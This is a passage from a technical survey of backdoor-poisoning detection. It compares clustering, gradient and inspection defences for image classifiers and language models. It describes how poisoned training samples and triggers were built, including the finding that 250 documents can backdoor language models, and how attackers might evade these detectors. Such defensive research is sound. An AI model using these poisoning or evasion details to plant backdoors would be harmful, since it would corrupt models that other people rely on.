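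Some attacks have no fixed target, and the trigger only has to make the network give some wrong answer. Their poisoned samples have random wrong labels, so each class may receive poison from every other class. Distance rules would then have no single source class to find, and one relabelled sample would reveal little about the next. When Hou and colleagues tested activation clustering on these attacks and on all-to-all ones, it caught almost none of the poison, which is much worse than in the all-to-all tests in the table. The two research groups used different networks and settings, so the number of target classes alone doesn't determine the result.

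### Separation in another layer

Activation clustering usually examines only the last hidden layer. By that layer, the network has almost finished turning an image into a class, and training has pushed it to represent all samples with the same label similarly. Poisoned samples may be more distinct in earlier layers.

Jebreel and colleagues measured this by averaging the activations of clean target-class samples in each layer and calculating the cosine similarity between that average and the activations of other samples. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the later layers, clean samples moved towards the average before poisoned ones did. The gap grew until the trigger took effect and the poisoned samples moved towards the target class. For the patch attack on traffic signs, the two groups were similar again by the last layer before classification.

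The gap was usually largest in the layer where the similarity of the clean samples rose most, or in one of the two layers before it. A defender can find that layer using only trusted data. The defence adds up a sample's similarities in these three layers and flags the sample if the total is too far below normal, with a suggested threshold of 2.5 standard deviations.

| Method | CIFAR-10, detection | CIFAR-10, false alarms | Traffic signs, detection | Traffic signs, false alarms |
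|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| SCAn | 79.9% | 1.6% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Three chosen layers | 98.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 5.9% |

These are averages over six attacks. The defence checks inputs to a finished model instead of cleaning a training set, so the results may not carry over exactly. Jebreel and colleagues also report that existing detectors can benefit from the same choice of layer.

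Other results support looking beyond the last layer. Yuan and colleagues found that gradients separated poisoned samples best in the later intermediate convolutional layers, and FLARE combines several layers for a similar reason. But Guo and colleagues found that CCA-UD performed about equally well in every layer when they compressed the activations with UMAP. Some of the apparent overlap between poisoned and clean samples may therefore come from the compression, since PCA can drop the direction that separates a small group of poisoned samples from the rest.

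Checking every layer for a suspicious split would find more poison but cause more false alarms. If the test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean class at each of 17 layers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 58%. Neighbouring layers are closely related, so the real figure should be lower, but a defender who searches many layers still needs a stricter threshold.

### Why benchmark results disagree

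Averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues measured the following rates. STRIP perturbs each input and checks how uncertain the predictions become.

| Method | PreAct-ResNet18, detection | False alarms | VGG19, detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 6.6% | 1.9% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 10.7% | 2.6% | 16.9% | 2.2% |
| Beatrix | 23.9% | 8.6% | 44.6% | 6.5% |
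| STRIP | 51.2% | 10.7% | 49.4% | 11.1% |
| SCAn | 72.8% | 0.6% | 52.8% | 0.3% |
| Cognitive Distillation | 76.8% | 32.2% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| Gradient circular distribution | 96.7% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 1.9% |

Activation clustering ranks last with PreAct-ResNet18, at 6.6%, while Jebreel and colleagues measured 96.9% on the same dataset. The rule for choosing a cluster may explain much of this gap. BackdoorBench offers four such rules for activation clustering, so any result for the method depends on which rule was used. Jebreel and colleagues found false alarm rates of 31% to 34% on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the rule that always marks the smaller cluster. A rule with a cut-off can flag nothing in a class, which is consistent with the attacks where Yuan and colleagues saw no flags.

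The poisoning ratio also distorts the comparison. On CIFAR-10, about half of the target class was poison in most of these attacks, and Yuan and colleagues suggest this may have caused activation clustering to fail. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with about 450 training images each, so poisoning 10% of the dataset makes the target class roughly 95% poison. Activation clustering's average detection rate of 3.6% there is therefore almost no evidence about whether the activations separated.

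SCAn caught all the patch poison in that class without a false alarm. It can't have done this just by marking the smaller group as poisoned, which is what the version used by Guo and colleagues did when it failed at 55% poison.

Beatrix did much better in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, with an average AUC of at least 0.9 against all three attacks on MNIST. They gave it 100 trusted samples per class, while Yuan and colleagues gave it ten, and MNIST is a simpler dataset. FLARE's high detection rates come from another set-up, so we can't tell from them whether it is better than the gradient method.

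### What a negative result is worth

The absence of a suspicious split doesn't show that a class is clean. How much reassurance it gives depends on how often the test misses an attack. Let π be the defender's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the dataset is poisoned, and let m be the share of attacks that the test misses. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance of poison after a negative result is

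πm / (πm + 1 − π).

An attack counts as missed here if the method finds less than a quarter of its poisoned samples. In the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks with PreAct-ResNet18, activation clustering missed ten, SCAn missed three and the gradient method missed none. If π is 10%, a negative result from activation clustering would lower the chance of poison to only 8.5%, and a negative result from SCAn would lower it to 2.7%.

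For the gradient method, the formula gives a zero chance of poison after a negative result, but twelve successes can't establish that. A method that misses 22% of attacks still has a 5% chance of detecting twelve in a row. With that miss rate, the chance of poison would be 2.4%.

These calculations treat the attack as a random draw from the benchmark, but a real attacker can choose one to evade the defence. Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can poison data in ways that weaken the separation while the backdoor still works and accuracy on clean data hardly falls. If the test always misses the chosen attack, m is 1 and the chance of poison stays at 10%. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox manual tells users of its activation clustering tool to keep the method's limitations in mind and links to a paper about them.

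Detection also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, activation clustering and SCAn found almost nothing, so a negative result from either is almost no evidence that an attack of that size is absent.

Poisoned samples can remain in the data even after a successful detection. Yuan and colleagues removed the samples that the gradient method had flagged and retrained the network. In seven of nine attacks, the trigger then worked at most 2.1% of the time. The Input-Aware trigger still worked 9.7% of the time, because the method had missed about 12% of its poisoned samples.

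## Text and language-model training data

Nearly all the results so far come from image classifiers. The same scheme fits text classifiers, because their training samples also have class labels, such as "negative" for a film review. It does not fit large language models (LLMs), which write their answers, because their training data has no fixed set of labels to sort samples by. Two correct answers to one question may also share hardly any words, and the datasets can be far too large to cluster all at once.

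### CUBE: keeping the largest cluster of each label

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adapted activation clustering to text classifiers. Its method, CUBE, trains a network on the suspect data, takes each sample's last hidden state (its activations in the final layer) and compresses it to ten dimensions with UMAP. It then clusters the samples with HDBSCAN and keeps only the largest cluster for each label.

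CUBE's rule assumes that the clean samples of a label form one cluster, larger than any poisoned one. Suppose a label splits into clusters of 60%, 25% and 15%, and only the last is poisoned. CUBE then deletes 40% of the label's samples, though only 15% are poisoned. But it also removes poison that has split into several small clusters, perhaps because the attacker used several triggers.

Cui and colleagues tested it with BERT, a small language model, on 6,920 sentences from film reviews. They poisoned 10% of the sentences. About half of those already had the target label, so poison made up roughly 18% of the target class. The table shows how often each trigger still worked after training.

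| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| A grammatical structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| A writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The last column is above zero because rewriting a sentence can make even a clean network misclassify it. Four other defences left the last two backdoors working more than 80% of the time, since most of those defences look for suspicious words and these triggers have none. CUBE was less reliable on a hate-speech dataset, where the rare-word trigger still worked every time.

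### What replaces the class and the activations

Without labels, a defender can treat the whole dataset as one class, or group samples by type of prompt, such as translations, factual questions and harmful requests. The defender also needs a numerical representation of each sample, and hidden states are the closest equivalent of a classifier's activations. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) provides some evidence that they separate. It plots the final-layer hidden states of a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model and reports that inputs with triggers form clusters well apart from ordinary ones. But this evidence comes from plotting inputs to an already trained model, not from testing a rule for picking the poisoned cluster.

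Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, tested CUBE on four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 samples each, with 10% of the samples poisoned. The attacker's goal was to make the model answer correctly but add a sentence containing a malicious link. With Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, CUBE found all the poisoned samples but also discarded 10% to 66% of the clean ones.

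In one dataset, the hidden states of the clean samples formed two separate clusters, and so did those of the poisoned samples. A rule that keeps only the largest cluster therefore discards a large part of the clean data. Training a classifier pulls samples with the same label together, but training on free-form answers has no such effect.

### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead. Here the gradient of a sample shows how training on that sample would change the model's weights. GraCeFul needs no training on the poisoned data beforehand. It works as follows:

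1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the output layer, which turns hidden states into scores for every token (a word or part of a word). In Llama-2-7B this is a grid of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. Divide the whole dataset into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and delete the smaller cluster.

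The second step rests on an earlier finding that models learn backdoors faster than normal behaviour in the slowly varying part of this representation. It isn't obvious why slow variation should matter here, because the order of tokens in a vocabulary is largely arbitrary. Wu and colleagues don't report results without the transform. The last step applies the simple version of the size rule to the whole dataset, so it works only if poisoned examples are a minority.

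The table covers three attacks on Llama-2-7B with different triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence, and a pair of words that must appear in different parts of the prompt. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

| Dataset | CUBE, detection | CUBE, false alarms | GraCeFul, detection | GraCeFul, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 22–33% | 87–89% | 0% |
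| FreebaseQA | 100% | 35–39% | 100% | 0% |
| NQ | 100% | 10–66% | 98–99.6% | 0% |
| CoQA | 100% | 44–50% | 99.6–100% | 0% |

When the model was trained on the filtered data, the triggers never worked, even on WebQA, where GraCeFul had left in about 40 of the 340 poisoned samples. Results were similar for another model, Vicuna-7B. Replacing hierarchical clustering with k-means made no difference to the backdoors on FreebaseQA, so the features seem to matter more than the clustering method. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, since the triggers still worked 60% to 99% of the time when the gradients came from the first attention layer.

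GraCeFul did much worse in the tests reported in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). On 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English sentences, it caught 49% of the poisoned samples when the triggers were words and 34% when they were combinations of words. On CoQA, it flagged 17% to 21% of the clean samples. The word and combination attacks used three triggers, each with its own malicious sentence. GraCeFul makes only two clusters, so it has no good way to represent three kinds of poison and the clean data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to its assumption of a single trigger and its sensitivity to noise.

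### RFTC: treating the loosest cluster as clean

RFTC, a proposed alternative, uses only the response text. It assumes that poisoned responses repeat the same malicious wording, while clean responses vary.

RFTC first has a small reference model answer every prompt. It then splits each training response into short sentences and counts the pairs of neighbouring words each sentence shares with the reference answer. If any sentence has too little overlap, RFTC marks the sample as suspicious. For example, the malicious sentence "Get out of my way!" at the end of a translation should match nothing in the reference translation.

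RFTC then represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and groups the responses into up to ten clusters with k-means. It treats the cluster whose responses are farthest, on average, from its centre as clean and all the others as poison. This cohesiveness rule doesn't require poison to be a minority.

On two translation datasets and CoQA, RFTC caught 96% to nearly 100% of the poison in the main tests, with a false alarm rate of 0.0%. The first stage mattered because clustering alone was unstable when poison was scarce:

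| Poison per trigger | Trigger | Clustering alone, detection | False alarms | RFTC, detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Word | 99.7% | 23.2% | 65.4% | 0% |
| 1% | Combination | 67.8% | 23.5% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 1% | Syntactic | 99.0% | 43.8% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2% | Word | 65.9% | 0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| 2% | Combination | 33.1% | 0% | 98.7% | 0% |
| 5% | Combination | 97.8% | 0% | 97.3% | 0% |

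Several detection rates are close to one third or two thirds. The word and combination attacks use three triggers, so the method most likely detected one or two kinds of poison and missed the others completely.

RFTC also always labels all but one cluster as poisoned, even when there has been no attack. On clean data, it flagged 0.04% of one translation dataset, 4.7% of the other, and 9.4% of CoQA. Clean responses can also be repetitive, for instance when a dataset contains many standard refusals or legal notices. An attacker could presumably evade the rule by wording each malicious response differently.

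### GradSentry: scoring samples without clusters

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid choosing between clusters by giving each sample its own score. They use part of the same output-layer gradient as GraCeFul and break it down into independent patterns. The strengths of these patterns are the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. With p_j as the share of σ_j in the sum of the 16 largest, the score is

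H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16.

H ranges from near 0 when one pattern dominates to 1 when all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues expect a poisoned sample to score higher because it has to both preserve the normal answer and teach the backdoor. They place the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

In 16 tests on the same four question-answering datasets, GradSentry found all the poisoned samples. By the same calculation as before, it also flagged 8% to 10% of the clean samples on WebQA and less than 1% on the others. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its average F1 score was 98.8%, while the scores of CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less. Both keep the larger cluster, which at that point is the poisoned one.

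The high scores may simply reflect longer answers. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token that counts towards the loss, and each term adds at most one nonzero singular value. Clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens. If only the answer counts towards the loss, a five-token answer has at most five nonzero singular values, so its score can't exceed log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. Every poisoned answer had an extra sentence attached, which raises this limit. GraCeFul may benefit from the same difference in length. A fair test would need poisoned answers of normal length, such as a short wrong fact.

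### 250 documents

All these tests used datasets in which at least 1% of the samples were poisoned, but an attacker may need far less than that. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and universities tested whether attacking larger models takes more poisoned samples (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

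They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which means they trained them from scratch on general text. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

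Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

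A second experiment continued pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. A third experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) so that it would answer harmful questions when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

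Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant removed the pretraining backdoors. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor the much larger models now in use.

### The share of the data

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

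420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or one token in 620,000. The table compares this with 250 poisoned samples in fine-tuning sets of different sizes. The last column uses the earlier approximation for when k-means isolates the poison, in standard deviations of the clean data. Shares are by sample for fine-tuning and by token for pretraining.

| Training data | Poisoned share | Separation k-means needs |
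|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 clean samples | 20% | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 clean samples | 2.4% | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 clean samples | 0.25% | 16 |
| Pretraining, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 135 |
| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | about 630 |

A realistic trigger is unlikely to move a document 630 standard deviations from the rest, so k-means would instead split the corpus along some broad difference, such as computer code versus prose. If code made up 20% of the documents, a relative-size rule with a 35% cut-off would delete all the code and leave most of the poisoned documents in place.

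The rule still fails with a lower cut-off. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest corpus would contain about 155 million documents. A cut-off of 0.001% would then flag any cluster of fewer than 1,550 documents, and the web has many small natural groups, such as copies of one software licence or pages from a single shop.

The defender could also divide the corpus into many small clusters. For 250 poisoned documents to make up 15% of a cluster, the cluster could hold only about 1,700 documents, so there would be some 93,000 clusters. A rule with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 93 of them. Deleting those would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, which is probably acceptable unless they held the only texts on some subject. Getting the poisoned documents into one cluster is harder. Documents containing hundreds of random tokens would probably cluster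 together, though a simple filter for unpredictable text might find them with less effort. Pages that switch from English to German also occur naturally, and clustering by subject could scatter the poisoned ones across the whole corpus.

Cluster rules are more promising for fine-tuning sets. If 250 poisoned samples are mixed with 1,000 clean ones, they make up 20% of the set, well within the range where the size rule worked on images. Among 100,000 clean samples, their share falls to about 0.25%, which is smaller than any that Wu, Chen, Zhao or their colleagues tested.

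Grouping by prompt type would raise the poisoned share again, but could raise it too far for the size rule to work. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments used equal numbers of harmful questions with and without the trigger, so if a defender clustered only the harmful questions, half of them would be poisoned.

### Untested at pretraining scale

None of these papers tests a cluster rule on a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues did not test any clustering defence; they call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned samples. Zhao and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

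Computing a score for each document may be practical. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample with a 7-billion-parameter model, so one machine would need one to three months to score 155 million samples, and many machines could share the work. But real documents are longer and would take more time. Their length also removes any advantage that came from comparing short answers with slightly longer ones.

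Comparing documents with each other is much harder. A set of 5,000 samples has about 12.5 million pairs, but 155 million documents have about 12 quadrillion. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran out of memory on a 256-gigabyte machine when they tried to cluster a full, unfiltered translation dataset. A defender could cluster random samples of the corpus instead, but a random 1% would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents.

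The evidence for smaller datasets is also limited. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, criticises the field for relying on toy datasets and fixed triggers, and for leaving out attackers who adapt to the defence. The language-model tests described here mostly used a few thousand short questions, and the poisoned responses always contained one of a few fixed sentences.

The defender often doesn't have the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who receives only a finished model, because the attacker has deleted the poisoned data or the developer never released it. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and a defence has to recover the trigger from the model itself.

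## Inspecting the samples in a cluster

A defender who has the training data can also inspect the samples directly. The rules described so far measure only whether a group of samples is unusual, but whether the samples are poisoned depends on their content, labels and origin. A cluster score reflects these only indirectly, while a person can often check the content and labels at a glance.

Inspecting samples by hand takes time, so it comes after the automatic rules. Chen and colleagues treat the results of those rules as alerts, which a user may want to verify before acting. They suggest summarising each cluster so the user doesn't have to open every file.

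### Mosaics, average images and topic words

A mosaic is a grid of shrunken copies of every image in a cluster. Chen and colleagues made one for a cluster of traffic signs labelled "speed limit", and it showed stop signs with a note stuck on them. A viewer can see from the grid that the labels are wrong, what the right label is, and that the signs share a mark unrelated to their meaning. The mosaic therefore resolves whether this class was poisoned, which the silhouette score had left in doubt.

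The average image gives each pixel its mean value over the cluster. For images labelled 0, the average of one cluster looked like a 0 and the average of the other looked like a 9, the source class of the poison. A person can check an average at a glance, but it can hide small groups. If 10% of the images in a cluster have a sticker, the sticker appears in the average at a tenth of its strength, whereas a mosaic shows every sticker in full.

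Averaging the images in a cluster may also reveal triggers too faint to see in a mosaic. Suppose an attacker adds the same wave pattern, 10 grey levels strong, to 1,000 correctly labelled photographs whose pixels have a standard deviation of 60. The pattern is hard to see in any single photograph. If the defender averages the poisoned photographs and subtracts the average of 1,000 clean ones from the same class, the random variation in the difference is only about 60 × √(2/1,000), or 2.7 grey levels, while the pattern remains 10 grey levels strong. It should be visible with the contrast turned up. This works only if the clustering has separated the poison and the pattern is in the same place in every image.

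For text, Chen and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur together. They first reduced words to their stems and removed very common ones, including those common across the whole dataset, so that differences between the clusters would stand out. The table shows the result for film reviews labelled negative.

| | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
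|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 4,798 | 479 |
| First topic | little, get, feel, stori, enough, minut | travelerthehors, good, fun, stori, feel |
| Second topic | bad, good, stori, never, point, dull | travelerthehors, funni, well, man, stori, ever |

Both topics of the smaller cluster begin with the attacker's signature, "travelerthehorse". They also contain words of praise, which are odd in negative reviews. "Fun" is better evidence than "good", because "good" appears in the larger cluster too. The defender then reads a few of the 479 reviews. One calls its film "Best indie of the year, so far" and ends with the signature. This positive review has a negative label and a meaningless word attached, so the defender can conclude that the cluster is poisoned.

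Topic words worked well here because the trigger was itself a word. A trigger that is a grammatical structure or a writing style would not appear in the list, although words of praise in samples labelled negative might still reveal the poison.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a function, *visualize_clusters*, that makes a mosaic of the original images in each cluster of each class and can save it to a file. The library's paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, gives another example, a cluster of handwritten 4s with a small dot in the bottom right corner.

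### Four questions about a cluster

The stop signs are an easy case because they are both mislabelled and marked. For other clusters, it helps to check separately whether the content matches the label and whether the samples share an irrelevant mark.

| | Shared irrelevant mark | No visible mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content doesn't match the label | Probably a backdoor | Labelling mistakes, or a hidden trigger |
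| Content matches the label | Clean-label attack, or a natural artefact | Real subgroup, or a hidden trigger |

Sohoni and colleagues found coloured patches beside benign skin lesions. The patches are natural artefacts, but a person who looked only at the images could easily mistake them for a clean-label attack.

A third question is whether the samples share a source or a date. If one contributor uploaded all the marked signs in one week, while the other speed-limit signs came from twenty contributors over a year, an attack becomes more likely. But harmless groups can share a source too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use tissue images from two hospitals, tinted pink at one and purple at the other. They point out that one hospital might mainly do routine screening and the other treat breast cancer,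 so the tint would correlate with the diagnosis without any attacker.

IBM's patent *Detecting and mitigating poison attacks using data provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers the use of such records. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes a provenance defence, which lists suspected sources with differences in the model's performance. Chen and colleagues object that performance-based methods don't suit backdoors, because the defender has no triggered samples on which to measure the harm. For inspection, showing each sample's source and date next to its picture may be more useful.

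The last step is to judge whether a rare but real subgroup would look like this, which requires knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know that a country shows some speed limits on electronic signs may mistake a cluster of them for a suspicious pattern of dots. In Khaddaj and colleagues' example of cats in hats, the pictures would look the same whether they occurred naturally or were planted by an attacker, so only their origin could show which they were.

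A defender who suspects a mark can also test it by pasting it onto clean images from other classes. If the network then assigns those images to the suspect class, the mark works as a trigger, regardless of who put it there. People can do this well with the right tools. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), 15 people with a computer science background examined classifiers and constructed possible triggers. Three groups with different aids recognised 97%, 80% and 8% of the poisoned classifiers.

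### How many samples to look at

If a share q of a cluster is poisoned, the chance that n randomly chosen samples are all clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned sample, a reviewer therefore needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q),

rounded up. This assumes that the reviewer recognises poison on sight. If the reviewer recognises only a share r of it, rq replaces q.

| Poisoned share of the cluster | Samples needed, perfect reviewer | Samples needed, reviewer who recognises half |
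|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If a rule has found the poison, most of the samples in the cluster it picks should be poisoned, and inspecting ten is plenty. Showing that a class is clean takes many more. Some MNIST backdoors worked at a poisoning ratio of 2.5%. If k-means fails to split such a class usefully, a reviewer who never misses a poisoned image would need to inspect 119 images to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A mosaic makes this feasible, since 306 thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels fit into a picture of 576 by 544, but the trigger must be visible at that size or the labels must be visibly wrong.

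Even several mislabelled samples don't prove an attack, since honest labelling mistakes can cluster too. A mark that appears on the mislabelled samples but not on correctly labelled ones is much stronger evidence.

*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) uses clustering only to speed up manual inspection. It concerns models that predict where nearby cars will drive. The backdoor makes them predict, for instance, sudden braking. The researchers clustered 9,041 scenes with k-means and calculated how many scenes a person must view in each cluster to have at most a 1% chance of missing the planted behaviour. Seven scenes are enough when half of the cluster is poisoned, and two when more than 90% is. The total across all clusters was below 200 scenes even when only 5% of the data was poisoned.

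However, by the same formula, 90 scenes drawn at random from the whole dataset would also have a 99% chance of including a poisoned one. At that poisoning rate, clustering doesn't reduce the number of scenes to view. It probably helps because a person can recognise a planted pattern more easily when it appears in half of a cluster's scenes than in one scene out of twenty. The calculation also used the true share of poison in each cluster, which a defender doesn't know.

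### LABOR: people name the clusters

People can also contribute before any cluster looks suspicious. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback*, propose a method called LABOR that has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data with its labels.
2. Cluster the same data without using the labels, into as many clusters as there are classes.
3. Have a person look at 5 to 20 samples from each cluster and name the cluster after the category that most of them belong to.
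4. Remove every sample for which the classifier's prediction differs from the name of the cluster.

A stop sign with a sticker should be grouped with the other stop signs in step 2, because the false label can't influence the clustering. The person names that cluster "stop", but the backdoored classifier predicts "speed limit", and this mismatch marks the sample as poisoned. The method doesn't depend on how large the poisoned group is or whether a person can see the trigger.

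Thebaud's defence for spoken commands also clusters samples without using their labels, but then assigns each cluster its most common label. In LABOR a person chooses each cluster's label, so false labels don't determine it even when they outnumber the true ones.

The naming step takes little work. If a share p of a cluster belongs to its main category, the chance that more than half of n inspected samples do is

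Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With p = 80% and n = 15, this gives 99.6%. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a person would inspect 150 of the 50,000 images and have about a 96% chance of naming every cluster correctly. The result is less certain for clusters that mix two similar categories, such as cats and dogs.

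The table shows five of Luo and colleagues' tests. The backdoor's success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the network classifies as the target class.

| Data | Poisoned samples | Removed samples | Backdoor success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5,253 | 99.7%, 11.7% | 93.0%, 92.7% |
| MNIST | 600 | 6,128 | 99.96%, 10.3% | 99.8%, 99.1% |
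| COVID-19 lung scans | 10 | 29 | 87.6%, 9.7% | 91.2%, 89.6% |
| Film reviews | 250 | 576 | 92.6%, 7.8% | 90.3%, 88.6% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 10,000 | 28,579 | 93.3%, 12.4% | 85.1%, 83.7% |

LABOR removed the backdoors but also a lot of clean data. On CIFAR-10, at least 4,753 of the 5,253 images it removed were clean, which is about 10% of all the clean images. On ImageNet, it removed at least 20% of the clean images. The clustering had grouped these clean images with the wrong category, so they are likely to be unusual examples of their class. The small drop in overall accuracy may therefore understate the harm of removing them.

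The steps described should have caused even larger losses. The clustering was right for 82.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, so about 8,700 clean images would be in the wrong cluster, and most of those should not match the classifier's prediction. Either the clustering was more than 82.5% accurate on the training images, or the experiments included another check before removing a sample.

Luo and colleagues say that LABOR doesn't work against clean-label attacks, in which the cluster's name and the prediction match. They recommend running it alongside another defence, ASSET, which they say handles those attacks but has trouble with backdoors that work only on certain source classes.

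### Clustering the network's explanations

A mosaic shows what the samples have in common, but not whether the network uses it. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by clustering explanations of the network's decisions. It was designed to find irrelevant shortcuts that a network has learned, rather than attacks. One such shortcut is recognising horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

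Delzer and Bender describe how it works. First, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's score for a class among the pixels of an image. It goes backwards through the layers and gives each neuron i the relevance

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where z_ij is neuron i's contribution to neuron j in the next layer, and the sum over k covers all the neurons that feed into j. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the network's score. Plotted as a heatmap, they show which parts of the image mattered most.

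SpRAy then links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, uses the links to represent it by a few numbers, and clusters the heatmaps by those numbers with an ordinary method such as k-means. A person examines the clusters. If the speed-limit class contained one cluster of heatmaps that highlight the digits and another that highlight a yellow square below the word "stop", the reviewer would know where to look and that the square affects the decision.

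*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes SpRAy as a way to reduce human experts' workload. The paper's own method instead shows the expert counterfactuals, which are images altered until the classification changes. If removing a sticker from an image changes its classification from "speed limit" to "stop", the expert can see that the sticker caused the original classification.

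Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, applied the same kind of explanation directly to poisoned data. They ran k-means on heatmaps instead of activations and found that this consistently outperformed activation clustering, although activation clustering also did well on their attacks with correct labels.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) presents a newer method, related to SpRAy, that sorts explanations into typical cases, called prototypes, and outliers. In a class of cardboard cartons, the most characteristic feature of one prototype was a grey Chinese watermark across the whole image. The method also found a group of outliers with cats sitting in the cartons, and the network used cat features to recognise cartons. Because the watermark was part of a prototype, a rule that looks for small or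 unusual clusters might well have missed it.

These methods have some of the same weaknesses as activation clustering. Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on small datasets in which the rarest groups had 8 training images, or 2% of their class. They report that it had trouble with such severe imbalance and with complex features. In their task of recognising blond people, the shared feature was gender, which depends on many details of a face. Explanations based on gender form less clear clusters than those based on a watermark, which changes one part of an image.

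### How well people spot poison

Chen and colleagues' evidence for inspection consists of examples with conspicuous triggers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You, 2025) notes that earlier research on text backdoors had not thoroughly tested whether people notice them. Human annotators can easily detect ungrammatical or unusual text, but researchers had used automatic measures to judge how noticeable a trigger is, and their results often differed from the annotators' judgments.

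In two newer experiments, people saw five samples at a time and were asked to pick the poisoned one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people saw 200 such groups from each of three image datasets. They had learned beforehand what triggers typically look like, but did no better than chance.

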